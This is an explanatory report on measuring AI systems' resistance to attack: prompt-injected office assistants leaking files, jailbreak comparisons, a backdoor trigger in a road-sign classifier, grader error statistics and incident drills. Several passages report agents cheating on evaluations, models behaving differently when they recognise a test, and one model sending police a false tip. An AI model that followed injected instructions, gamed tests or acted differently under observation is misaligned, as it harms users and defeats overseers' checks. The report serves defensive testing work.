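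Agents that browse the web can also read malicious instructions in pictures and pop-ups. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that adaptive tests of defenses for these agents are still limited in scope. It gives the attacker up to ten rounds against a defended agent and, after each round, shows the attacker the agent's response or the defense's explanation. The company could use the same procedure with fewer rounds or less feedback if the attackers it faces would see less.

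These results mean that a near-zero success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that a defense will stop new ones, much as Tramèr and colleagues found with image classifiers. They don't mean that every defense is useless.

### Filters, training and permissions

The company can defend the assistant by filtering what it reads, by choosing a model whose developer trained it to resist injections, or by limiting what it can do. Each defense changes a different part of the system and needs its own test.

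| Defense | Part of the system | How to test it separately | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | The text going into or out of the model | Give it malicious and harmless emails, and count missed attacks and false alarms | Whether the model would have followed the emails it missed |
| Training | The model | Turn off the filter and count how often the model attempts the forbidden action | Whether another control would have stopped the action |
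| Permissions | The tools and accounts | Replace the model with a program that attempts every forbidden action | How often an attacker can hijack the model |

A filter can fail by missing attacks or by blocking harmless text. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found both problems in jailbreak detectors, which caught almost no adaptive attacks and flagged many harmless prompts that looked malicious. An email from the company's own security team about prompt injection could cause the same kind of false alarm. If employees receive a million outside emails a year, a false alarm rate of 1% would block about 10,000 harmless ones.

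Permissions work differently because ordinary software enforces them. If the assistant can't send files to new addresses, no wording in an email can change that, unless the software has a flaw or the assistant has permission to change the rule. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that in October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies recommended least-privilege access, which gives an agent only the permissions it needs. Their guidance mainly concerns agents in training and evaluation, but the principle suits the office assistant too.

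Permissions can't stop misuse of the actions the assistant needs for its work. The assistant could still hide an urgent email or send a false reply to an existing contact. Strict limits also make it less useful, so the company should repeat the usefulness check after adding them.

The company should also test all the defenses together. Suppose the filter catches 90% of malicious emails, the model follows 20% of those it reads, and permissions block 75% of the resulting actions. Multiplying the failure rates gives an attack success rate of 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.5%. But the 20% came from a test on all the emails, and the model may be more likely to follow those that get past the filter. If it follows 60% of them, the success rate is 1.5%. An adaptive attacker would look for emails that pass the filter and that the model follows.

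### Errors by automated graders

With hundreds of test runs, people can't easily read every transcript, so testers use software to decide which attacks succeeded. A simple program can check whether a file reached a certain address. Judging whether the assistant hid the attack from the employee usually takes another language model. Dziemian and colleagues used both methods in 32 of their 41 scenarios. Their model judge scored each answer from 0 to 10, and an answer needed more than 7 to pass. They chose this threshold from experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data, so a different one might have changed the success rates.

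Even a simple program can misjudge whether an attack succeeded. If it searches the outgoing mail for the file's name, it will miss a leak in which the assistant pastes only the file's contents into a message. If it searches the transcript for the attacker's address, it may count a warning to the employee as a successful attack.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack truly succeeds in 1% of runs, and the grader catches 90% of successes but also flags 2% of failures. It will report a success rate of 0.9% + 1.98%, or about 2.9%, which is nearly three times the true figure. If the testers know the grader's error rates, they can correct for them:

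true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The corrected rate here is (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 1%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimated error rates, so a person should read every run the grader marked as a success and a random sample of the others. Comparing two systems then requires statistical methods.

Graders of jailbreak tests have to decide what counts as an answer, because a model might agree to a harmful request and then provide nothing useful. CAISI therefore measured both how often GLM-5.2 complied and how much relevant detail its answers contained. In the cyber tests, the most effective jailbreak tended to make the answers less detailed, which the compliance rate alone would not have shown.

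Agents may also exploit mistakes in a test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe cases that CAISI found in its tests of coding and cyber skills. In one benchmark, agents were supposed to exploit a particular software flaw but sometimes crashed the server with a generic attack instead, and the grader accepted it. At least 4.8% of the logs for that benchmark contained a success achieved by cheating. These were capability tests, but a hijacking test has the same weakness if its scoring program checks for something slightly different from the harm it is meant to detect. Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing transcripts, using AI tools to help people search them.

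### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently if its input suggests that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. A simulated mailbox with six emails, invented names and a file called "secret" doesn't look much like a real office. The model might become more cautious, which would make the assistant look safer than it is, or it might follow the planted instruction because nothing in the simulation could cause real harm, which would make the assistant look less safe. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes the organization's recommendation that NIST develop ways of dealing with this problem.

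More realistic tests can help. For the competition's coding scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used copies of real software projects and based the earlier conversations on real transcripts. The company could fill its test mailbox with old emails, after removing private details, and give the files and senders ordinary names.

The company can also search the transcripts for signs that the model recognized the test. Suppose the model mentions a possible test in 40 of the 200 runs, and the attack succeeds in one of those 40 but in 19 of the other 160. The success rates are 2.5% and 11.9%, so the overall rate of 10% may underestimate the risk in a real office. But the attacks in those 40 runs may also have been clumsier, making them both more obvious as tests and less likely to succeed. To separate these explanations, the company can run the same attacks in an obviously artificial mailbox and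 in a realistic one. If the success rates are similar, recognition probably has little effect, although the model might still notice something artificial in both.

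## Calculating uncertainty and comparing results

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI office assistants, A and B, and attacks each one 200 times. A leaks a file in 30 runs and B in 44, so the attack success rates are 15% and 22%. A's rate is 7 percentage points lower, but both assistants' answers vary by chance, so a second round of tests might show a smaller gap or a higher rate for A.

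A confidence interval gives a range for the true difference. If the trials are independent, the usual 95% interval for two success rates p₁ and p₂, measured over n₁ and n₂ trials, is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to 14.6 points. If the company repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so the test doesn't settle which assistant is safer. It doesn't show that they are equally safe either, because a true gap of 14 points would also fit the result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7 points, the company would need about 480 independent attacks on each assistant.

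The common shortcut of checking whether the two assistants' separate intervals overlap can miss a real difference. If B had leaked in 48 runs, the intervals would be about 10% to 20% for A and 18% to 30% for B, which overlap slightly. But the interval for the difference would run from 1.3 to 16.7 points, which excludes zero.

The usual formula also fails when no attack succeeds, because it gives a margin of error of zero. A better estimate of the 95% upper limit in that case is about 3/n, where n is the number of independent trials. An assistant that withstands all 200 attacks could still have a true attack success rate of up to about 1.5%.

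### When 200 trials carry the information of 36

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but the company might have written 20 tasks and tried each one 10 times. Some tasks are easier to attack than others, so after an attack on a task has succeeded twice, a third success is more likely and adds less information.

The within-task correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results for one task are. It is 0 if knowing the task doesn't help to predict the result, and 1 if every attempt on a task gives the same result. With m attempts on each task, the effective number of independent trials is

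n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 200 trials provide as much information as about 36 independent trials (200/5.5). The margin of error for A's 15% grows from about 5 points to about 12. If the company had tested A and B on different sets of 20 tasks, the interval for the difference would run from about −11 to 25 points.

More attempts on the same tasks barely help. Running 100 attempts per task instead of 10 would take 2,000 trials on each assistant and raise the effective number only from 36 to 40. Keeping to 200 trials but spreading them over 100 tasks, with two attempts on each, would raise it to about 133. The company still needs some repeated attempts to measure how much the results vary within a task.

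The company can also narrow the interval without running extra trials by testing both assistants on the same tasks and subtracting A's rate from B's for each task. This removes much of the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. Suppose the 20 differences average 7 points and have a standard deviation of 14 points. The interval for the average difference is then about 0.4 to 13.6 points, which excludes zero.

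The UK's AI Security Institute describes evaluation data as repeated trials within questions and questions within subjects, often with several models answering the same questions. It says current statistical practice frequently overlooks this structure, and it developed a statistical method called HiBayES to account for each level.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which government testers applied HiBayES. Two models attempted each of 79 cybersecurity tasks 10 times. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 39 tasks, and the other did so in 45. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts but changed little over the next five.

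### NIST AI 800-3: the fixed test and the wider set

Whether the company should account for the choice of tasks depends on what it wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a test. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions the test could have included, of which the actual ones are a sample.

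Both may have the same best estimate, but their margins of error differ. The table illustrates the distinction using assistant A's 15% attack success rate and a within-task correlation of 0.5.

| What the company wants to know | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| How often the attacks work on these 20 tasks | ±3.5 points |
| How often they would work on similar tasks | ±12 points |
| Neither exactly: the usual formula with 200 independent trials | ±5 points |

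If the company wants to measure performance on only these 20 tasks, the uncertainty comes only from variation between attempts on the same task. If it wants to estimate performance on similar tasks, it must also account for the fact that a different set of 20 could have given a different result. The usual formula overstates the uncertainty in the first case and greatly understates it in the second.

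This can change the conclusion about A and B. The fixed-task interval for the difference on the same 20 tasks is about 1.6 to 12.4 points, so B is more vulnerable on those tasks. But the company still might not be able to say which assistant is more vulnerable on similar tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, reports the same pattern in real results, where some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

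The supplier of the road-sign classifier faces this choice with its five random seeds. Suppose the five runs leave 62.0%, 61.2%, 62.6%, 60.9% and 61.8% of the 1,000 photographs correctly labelled. The mean is 61.7% and the standard deviation is 0.67 points. For five scores, the 95% margin is 2.78 times the standard deviation divided by √5, or about 0.8 points. That margin covers only the attack's random choices on these photographs. To estimate accuracy on similar photographs, the supplier also has to allow for which 1,000 were chosen, and the margin for that is about 3 points however many seeds it runs.

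### What mixed models add and assume

Keller and colleagues also recommend a technique called a generalized linear mixed model. A simple version for the office assistants would be

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b

where p is the probability that an attack succeeds, a depends on the assistant, and b depends on the task. The left side converts a probability into a number that can take any value. The model treats the 20 values of b as random draws from a bell curve, and estimates how wide that curve is. This allows it to describe tasks outside the test.

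Testers in other fields have long used such models. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* gives an example from defense testing, in which results from the same day tend to be similar. A mixed model can account for differences between days and still support conclusions about days without testing.

Keller and colleagues tried the approach on 22 language models and three common benchmarks. When the statistical model suited the data, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods but had narrower intervals. It also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on questions asking whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic questions, the models answered each table question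 more consistently, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

This separation would help the company because two assistants with the same 15% attack success rate might need different fixes. If attacks succeed almost every time on a few tasks, the company can redesign those tasks or remove a permission. If attacks succeed occasionally on every task, it probably needs a defense that covers all of them.

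The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that the tasks' effects follow a bell curve. Attack results may not, since some emails work nearly every time and others never do. NIST says that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions, and testers should run these checks before reporting the narrower interval. Otherwise, it is safer to average each task's results and calculate the margin from the 20 averages.

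Another option is a model that allows for several groups of tasks with different success rates. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses such a model for repeated tests of one system. With five trials per task, its estimates closely followed results from 80 trials per task. The paper also treats prompt templates as tasks to estimate how much performance depends on wording. These results come from ordinary benchmarks, so a tester should try the method on attack data before relying on five trials.

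### The draft practices in NIST AI 800-2

AI 800-3 concerns the analysis of results. A companion document, AI 800-2, covers the whole process of running an automated benchmark, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft organizes its practices into three groups:

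- **Objectives and benchmarks:** decide what the evaluation is for and select suitable benchmarks.
- **Running the evaluation:** implement the test and carry it out.
- **Analysis and reporting:** analyze the results and report them.

NIST released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and accepted comments until March 31, but it doesn't appear to have published a final version. A test report that cites AI 800-2 should therefore call it a draft and give its date. The practices will be voluntary even in the final version.

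In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers who study agent reliability approve of the draft's three-part structure and offer their own findings as additions.

Neither this draft nor its closest international counterpart is a guide to attack testing. NIST limited the draft to automated benchmarks and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. The counterpart, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), was written for a network of government testing bodies and explicitly excludes red-teaming. It refers readers to AI 800-2, among other documents, for guidance on the particular problems of testing agents.

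### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Much of this advice still applies to attack tests, where the test items may be malicious emails instead of questions. The company should define what it is measuring, account for repeated attempts on the same task, choose its analysis before seeing the results, and publish its margins of error.

Generalized accuracy is harder to apply because it treats the test items as a sample from a larger set. No such set describes what an attacker will send, because an attacker looks for an email that works and then reuses it.

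Suppose the company tries 20 differently worded emails against assistant A. One succeeds 90% of the time and the other 19 succeed about 11% of the time, so the average is 15%. A confidence interval around 15% could be correct and still describe the danger poorly, because an attacker who discovers the best wording has a 90% chance of success. Adding more weak emails to the test would lower the average and narrow the interval without making the assistant safer.

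The company can solve part of this problem by treating the employees' choices differently from the attacker's. It can average the results over a sample of the tasks employees ordinarily give the assistant, but it should report the result for the most successful wording of the email, because the attacker chooses that wording. The road-sign supplier used the same reasoning when it counted a photograph as correct only if it survived every attack.

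Picking the most successful attack introduces a new error, because its result may be partly due to chance. Suppose all 20 emails have a true success rate of 15%, and the company tries each one 10 times. There is about a 64% chance that at least one will succeed four or more times. The company might then report a worst case of 40% or higher when the true figure is 15%. It can avoid this by running the most successful email again on fresh tasks and reporting only the new result, as NIST's center did in its hijacking tests of January 2025.

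As with image classifiers, even the corrected figure applies only to attacks that somebody tried. The best evidence of how much better the next attacker might do is how long the search for attacks lasted, who carried it out, and whether the success rate was still rising when they stopped.

### What two reports need to share

Vassilev and colleagues say in the NIST taxonomy that a lack of reliable benchmarks often makes it impossible to compare results from different papers, because the researchers used different assumptions and methods. Two companies' test reports can have the same problem even if both give careful margins of error.

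Eight conditions have to match before a reader can treat a difference between two numbers as a difference between two systems.

| Condition | What should match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's goal, access and knowledge | One attacker can only send emails, while the other can also change shared files |
| Attack and tuning | The method and the effort spent adapting it to the system | One team spent an afternoon on the attack and the other a month |
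| Budget | The size of the permitted change, or the limit on queries, time or money | Both reports give ε = 0.5, but one uses ℓ2 and the other ℓ∞ |
| Data | The photographs, tasks and files | One test has mostly easy tasks |
| System version | The exact model, system prompt and settings | The developer updated the model between the tests |
| Defenses | The filters and permissions in use | One team tested the model without its usual filter |
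| Scoring | The definition of success and the grader's error rates | One team counts drafted emails and the other only sent ones |
| Number of attempts | How many tries each goal gets, and how many must work | One result is per attempt and the other is for any success in ten |

A comparison can deliberately change one condition, for example by testing the same assistant with and without a filter, but the other seven have to stay the same.

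Tuning is the most difficult condition to match, because using identical attacks isn't always fair. If a team developed its emails against assistant A and then sent the same emails to B, B would have an advantage. Developing a separate attack against each assistant, with the same number of working hours and queries, often gives a better comparison. The result then shows how much an attacker can achieve with a given effort, which is close to what a buyer wants to know.

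### Comparisons that went wrong

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They examined how often published jailbreak comparisons meet such conditions.

One of their cases is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. The first tries different settings for the randomness of a model's answers, and the second searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. The reported success rates were 89% for the first and 31% for the second. But the first method generated 392 answers to each harmful request and used a scoring program to pick the most promising, while the second generated only one. A method with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of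 the time. The gap in success rates is therefore weak evidence that the first method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how much an attacker could achieve by repeating a request. They sent 160 unaltered requests to a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and generated 50 answers to each with the randomness set very high. At least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a complicated jailbreak should beat simple repetition before anyone calls it effective.

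Another problem was that some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the developer's rules for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such requests mainly shows that the model answers harmless questions.

Graders can also create a difference between two equally secure systems. In one of the paper's examples, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Yet it reports a success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply the following error rates:

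| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes the grader catches | 76% | 90% |
| Failures it wrongly counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

This can happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose graders often mistook one model's safe answers for harmful ones but rarely did so with other models. The company choosing between A and B should therefore estimate the grader's error rates separately for each assistant before correcting the results, since one overall accuracy figure for the grader wouldn't fix the problem.

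Reports rarely include enough detail for readers to correct a bad comparison. If the company keeps the result of every attempt, rather than one total for each task, another team can recalculate the rate per attempt, per task or for any number of tries.

An attack test needs to meet these conditions only when somebody uses the rate to rank systems or claim an improvement. A single leaked file proves a leak is possible, and the company can fix the cause without knowing whether the rate is 2% or 5%.

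### Testing models on one platform

Testing every model in the same place can meet many of these conditions. In April 2026, the Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed for models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. Users upload a model and run attacks on it to see how likely it is to behave incorrectly or expose sensitive data. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), the testbed allows "apples-to-apples comparisons" that show which models are most robust "and by what margin". FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* repeats the claim.

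A shared testbed can keep the attack software, scoring program and computing equipment the same for everyone, which is an advantage over two companies running separate tests. But the launch announcement doesn't specify the attacks, the perturbation budgets or the method of calculating uncertainty, so it isn't enough to support the claim about margins.

Identical settings can also produce unequal tests. Suppose two electricity companies upload models that forecast demand from the temperature. One model takes temperatures in degrees, and the other takes them on a scale from 0 to 1 that spans 50 degrees. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the temperature can shift by a tenth of a degree in the first model and by five degrees in the second. The second model would probably look less robust even if the two were equally good. The testers need to set the limit in degrees and convert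 it for each model.

A standard set of attacks can also favor a model that hides its gradient, as the tests of image classifiers showed. A buyer who uses Mjölnir results should ask whether anyone designed an attack for each model's defenses. If nobody did, the results compare only resistance to the standard attacks, though they may still help reject the weakest models.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) is a broader attempt to test models in a common way. MeriTalk reports that NIST announced it on July 27, 2026, with separate tracks for people who supply data and people who submit models. NIST keeps the test data secret, which prevents developers from training on it, and scores every model with the same metrics. The NIST announcement lists initial uses in quantum science, genomics and public safety, all of which involve analyzing images.

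AITE measures how well models do these jobs, not how well they resist attacks, so a high score in genomics is no reason to trust a model with an employee's mailbox. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting results to carry over to new data and tasks, because the program has only a few of each so far. NIST plans to expand the program in four phases, after which some broader conclusions might be possible.

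The arrangement could still serve as a model for security tests. NIST used a similar one to test backdoor detectors in TrojAI. The secret attacks would have to change regularly, because developers learn from repeated scores and real attackers change their methods. Outsiders couldn't check the attacks, so they would also have to trust the organization that holds them.

### Public trackers

Companies and nonprofits have started to publish their own comparisons. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks, including one that measures prompt injection. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

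A gap that large probably reflects a real difference under the tracker's conditions. The gap between Gemini 4 Argon and its sister model Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.5%, is too small to interpret without a margin of error. Ranking 20 models also means comparing 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally secure, testing each pair at the usual 95% level would still produce about nine or ten "significant" differences.

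Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same 2.3% as a plain attack success rate, omitting "within 15 attacks". A reader might then compare it directly with the 0.5% of attempts that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, which Gray Swan also ran. If each of those attempts had an independent 0.5% chance, attackers would succeed within 15 attempts about 7% of the time, which is more than 2.3%. Even so, the figures don't show which of the two models is more secure, because the scenarios and attacks also differed.

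The clustering problem also affects the tracker's results for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. iAfrica reports a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios. Since one scenario is 4% of the total, the 0.8% must come from repeated runs or partial scores. Repeated runs may make the figure look precise, but it still covers only 25 scenarios.

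Gray Swan, a vendor, developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. An Nvidia model ranked last on prompt injection, which is some evidence that the partnership didn't distort that result. Outside researchers would have more reason to trust the figures if they could repeat the tests.

Other trackers use different units. The nonprofit FAR.AI measures the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", which it defines as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives a cost of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI lists their cost as more than $14,200. Cost is a helpful unit because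 it includes the attacker's effort, but it depends heavily on the search method, so an attacker with a better one might spend much less.

Scale AI's *Fortress* publishes two scores, one for harmful answers and one for refusing harmless requests. The security company CalypsoAI combines its results into an index on which a higher score is better. According to Help Net Security's *CalypsoAI Security Leaderboard offers safety ranking of major GenAI models* (2025), the company does this because a plain attack success rate treats minor and disastrous attacks alike. The criticism is fair, but an index depends on the weights its designers chose, and nobody can convert it back into a probability.

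A buyer can't combine these rankings by averaging a model's places. Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor result on FAR.AI's test is compatible with Gemini 4 Argon's good result on Gray Swan's, because the models are different and one test used jailbreaks while the other used prompt injection. The prompt injection results are more relevant to the office assistant, so the company could use them to choose three or four candidates and then run its own test on those.

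### The same test in several laboratories

The best way to find out whether a test gives comparable results is to have several laboratories run it independently. No published study seems to have done this for an attack on an AI system, although one may exist. Two government exercises come close.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint evaluation by the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore. The institutes agreed on 12 tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, and tested three agents. Each institute built its own test software. In both, a second language model played the user, but in Korea's software the agent had to call that model as a tool, while Singapore's alternated between the agent and the user.

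This design is good for testing whether a conclusion holds when a different laboratory runs the test. No agent was fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios. But the tasks contained no attacker, so the exercise measured accidental leaks rather than security. The institutes also allowed many details to differ at once, so if their results for a task disagreed, they couldn't easily tell whether the cause was the simulated user, the tools or something else.

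Seah and colleagues describe the larger exercise, which involved testing bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources first published *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) in July 2025. One part of the exercise included hidden malicious instructions. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, and the other participants translated the tasks and judged the results in their own languages. This arrangement can reveal disagreements about scoring, but not differences between laboratories' test setups.

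Human annotators disagreed with one automated grader on 15% to 36% of the tasks and with the other on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. They sometimes disagreed with each other too, for example about whether sending personal data to a doctor was acceptable. Each model was run only once on 156 tasks per language, so a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks. Seah and colleagues therefore gave more weight to patterns of behavior than to exact scores.

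In another part of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same two cybersecurity benchmarks on the same two models. They first checked that their setups were consistent, then each changed different settings. Most changes, such as removing a tool or rewording the instructions, had little effect. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Because this part measured the models' skill at attacking, it can't show whether three laboratories would agree on how easily an attacker could hijack an assistant.

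A proper study would separate the variation within a laboratory from the variation between laboratories. Suppose five laboratories each run the office assistant test four times, with the same emails, tasks and written procedure. Their average attack success rates are 9%, 11%, 12%, 15% and 18%, and repeated runs within a laboratory have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The five averages have a variance of 12.5. Subtracting 1 for the variation between runs leaves a variance between laboratories of 11.5. Adding the variance within a laboratory, 4, gives 15.5, so single results from different laboratories have a standard deviation of about 3.9 percentage points.

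From these figures, the organizers can calculate that two single results for the same assistant should differ by less than 5.5 points about 95% of the time if one laboratory ran both tests, and by less than 10.9 points if two laboratories did. A 7-point gap like the one between A and B would therefore suggest a real difference if both results came from one laboratory. If they came from different laboratories, the gap could easily be due to differences between the laboratories.

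## Testing recovery and deciding when to test again

An attack success rate doesn't measure resilience, the ability to keep functioning through an attack and return to normal. If malicious emails get the office assistant to leak a file 5% of the time, the company still doesn't know whether its staff would notice a leak within a minute or after three months, or whether they would need an hour or a week to make the assistant safe again.

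### Measuring what an attack costs

Four measurements describe how a system copes with a successful attack:

- Time to detect runs from the start of the attack until a person or program raises the alarm.
- Time to contain runs from the alarm until the attack can do no further harm.
- Performance held during the attack is how well the system still works, such as the share of signs it reads correctly.
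- Time to restore runs from containment until the system passes an agreed test and returns to normal service.

Suppose an attacker disrupts two vision systems for cars, X and Y. Each system's loss in point-hours is its drop in accuracy, in percentage points, multiplied by the number of hours the drop lasts.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Accuracy during the attack | 71% | 60% |
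| Time until accuracy returned to normal | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Loss | 23 × 6 = 138 point-hours | 34 × 1 = 34 point-hours |

System X resists the attack better, but System Y loses less accuracy overall. If each reads 1,000 signs an hour, the attack causes 1,380 extra errors in X and 340 in Y. The ranking would reverse if attacks succeeded five times as often against Y, because its expected loss would then be 170 point-hours for every 138 lost by X. A buyer therefore also needs to know the attack success rate for each system.

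A one-point drop lasting 34 hours also equals a 34-point drop lasting one hour when measured in point-hours, although a car might cope with the small drop and crash during the large one. The supplier should therefore set a minimum accuracy too. For leaked files, it makes more sense to count how many got out before containment, because nobody can make them secret again.

Timing each stage separately shows where to improve. If X's six hours consist of four hours to detect, half an hour to contain and an hour and a half to restore, halving the detection time saves 46 point-hours, while halving the restoration time saves only about 17.

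Detection can take much longer than four hours. In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic says the tip went undetected for 72 days.

### A recovery exercise for a poisoned model

The supplier of the road-sign classifier can rehearse a recovery by reusing the backdoor from its poisoning test, in which a yellow square made the classifier read a stop sign as "speed limit 50". The exercise's organizers install the poisoned classifier in test cars on a closed track and occasionally show the cars a stop sign with the yellow square on it. They don't tell the response team what the trigger is or when the exercise starts.

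| Step | What the response team does | What the organizers record |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices that the classifier keeps disagreeing with the stored map | Time from the first marked sign to the alarm |
| Isolate | Switches the cars to the stored map, stops software updates and saves a copy of the poisoned model | Time until the last car stops using the classifier, and how well the cars drive without it |
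| Roll back | Installs an earlier version of the classifier | Whether that version is older than the poison |
| Verify | Checks the restored file's checksum and tests the classifier | Clean accuracy, and the attack success rate with the planted trigger |
| Retest | Fixes the training process, then adds the same poison and a variation of it | Whether the new process keeps the poison out |

A monitor that tracks average accuracy would probably miss this attack, because the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. Comparing readings with the map might detect it, but only for signs on the map.

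Rolling back to an earlier version may not remove a backdoor. Suppose an attacker added the poisoned photographs in March, and the supplier trained new versions in April, June and August. If the team discovers the backdoor in September and goes back to the June version, the backdoor will still be there. A February version would predate the poisoning but might lack defenses the supplier added later, so the supplier has to repeat its evasion tests on whichever version it restores.

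In a real incident, the team may never learn what the trigger was. The exercise is useful partly because the organizers know the trigger and can check whether the team was right to declare the classifier clean. They could also plant a second trigger to see whether the team stops looking after finding one.

Dioptra can handle the parts that involve only the model. The supplier can use it to train the poisoned classifier, store each version as an artifact, and run identical tests on every version it might restore. But a Dioptra job can't show whether an engineer would notice an alarm at night, know who could take the classifier out of service, or have a reliable way to update the cars. To test those, the supplier has to run a drill on the whole system.

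Ordinary cybersecurity drills show how much organizations can differ in detecting and containing attacks. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes simulated attacks on two critical infrastructure organizations that had asked CISA to test them. At one, CISA's team broke into several workstations and gained wider access without security staff raising the alarm. At the other, staff caught and isolated the initial intrusion.

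Average detection time leaves out attacks that nobody detects, which makes the results look better. If the supplier's team detects six of ten attacks after an average of two hours, the report should also state that the team missed the other four.

A tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented incident, is cheaper than a live drill. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, describes a 60-minute version about a fictional AI system. Such an exercise can show whether people know whom to call, but it can't measure how long they would take to detect an incident, because the organizers tell them about it.

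A tabletop exercise can also test a plan for containment. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing a decision tree that shows what staff can isolate without breaking the service and the consequences of doing nothing. He also recommends listing every account and key that an AI system uses.

### Detection, evidence and containment in IR 8621

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 and published the findings in November as Internal Report (IR) 8621. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's notice of the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The findings are participants' views rather than experimental results, so they can help testers choose what to test but don't show how often each problem occurs.

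ExecutiveGov reports that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss prompt injections, changes in a model's behavior and unauthorized actions by agents. When the office assistant leaks a file by email, for example, the network traffic looks like a normal message from an authorized account. Participants recommended also recording activity in the "reasoning layer", where a model determines its actions. The company could replay 20 known hijackings and compare how many its monitoring detects with and without those records.

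Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions. Vendors may also hold some of the records needed as evidence. According to MeriTalk, participants told NIST that saved prompts and outputs could expose sensitive information. The company can test both concerns by asking investigators to identify the email that caused a leak, first from the full records and then from a version without private details.

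Containment is harder with agents because they use several connected services, so isolating one machine may not stop the harm. Participants suggested containing an agent by revoking its credentials and limiting its permissions. But if a hijacked assistant has set up a rule that forwards all of an employee's email to an outsider, the mail service could keep forwarding messages after the company shuts down the assistant and revokes its access. The drill should therefore continue until the outsider's test account stops receiving messages.

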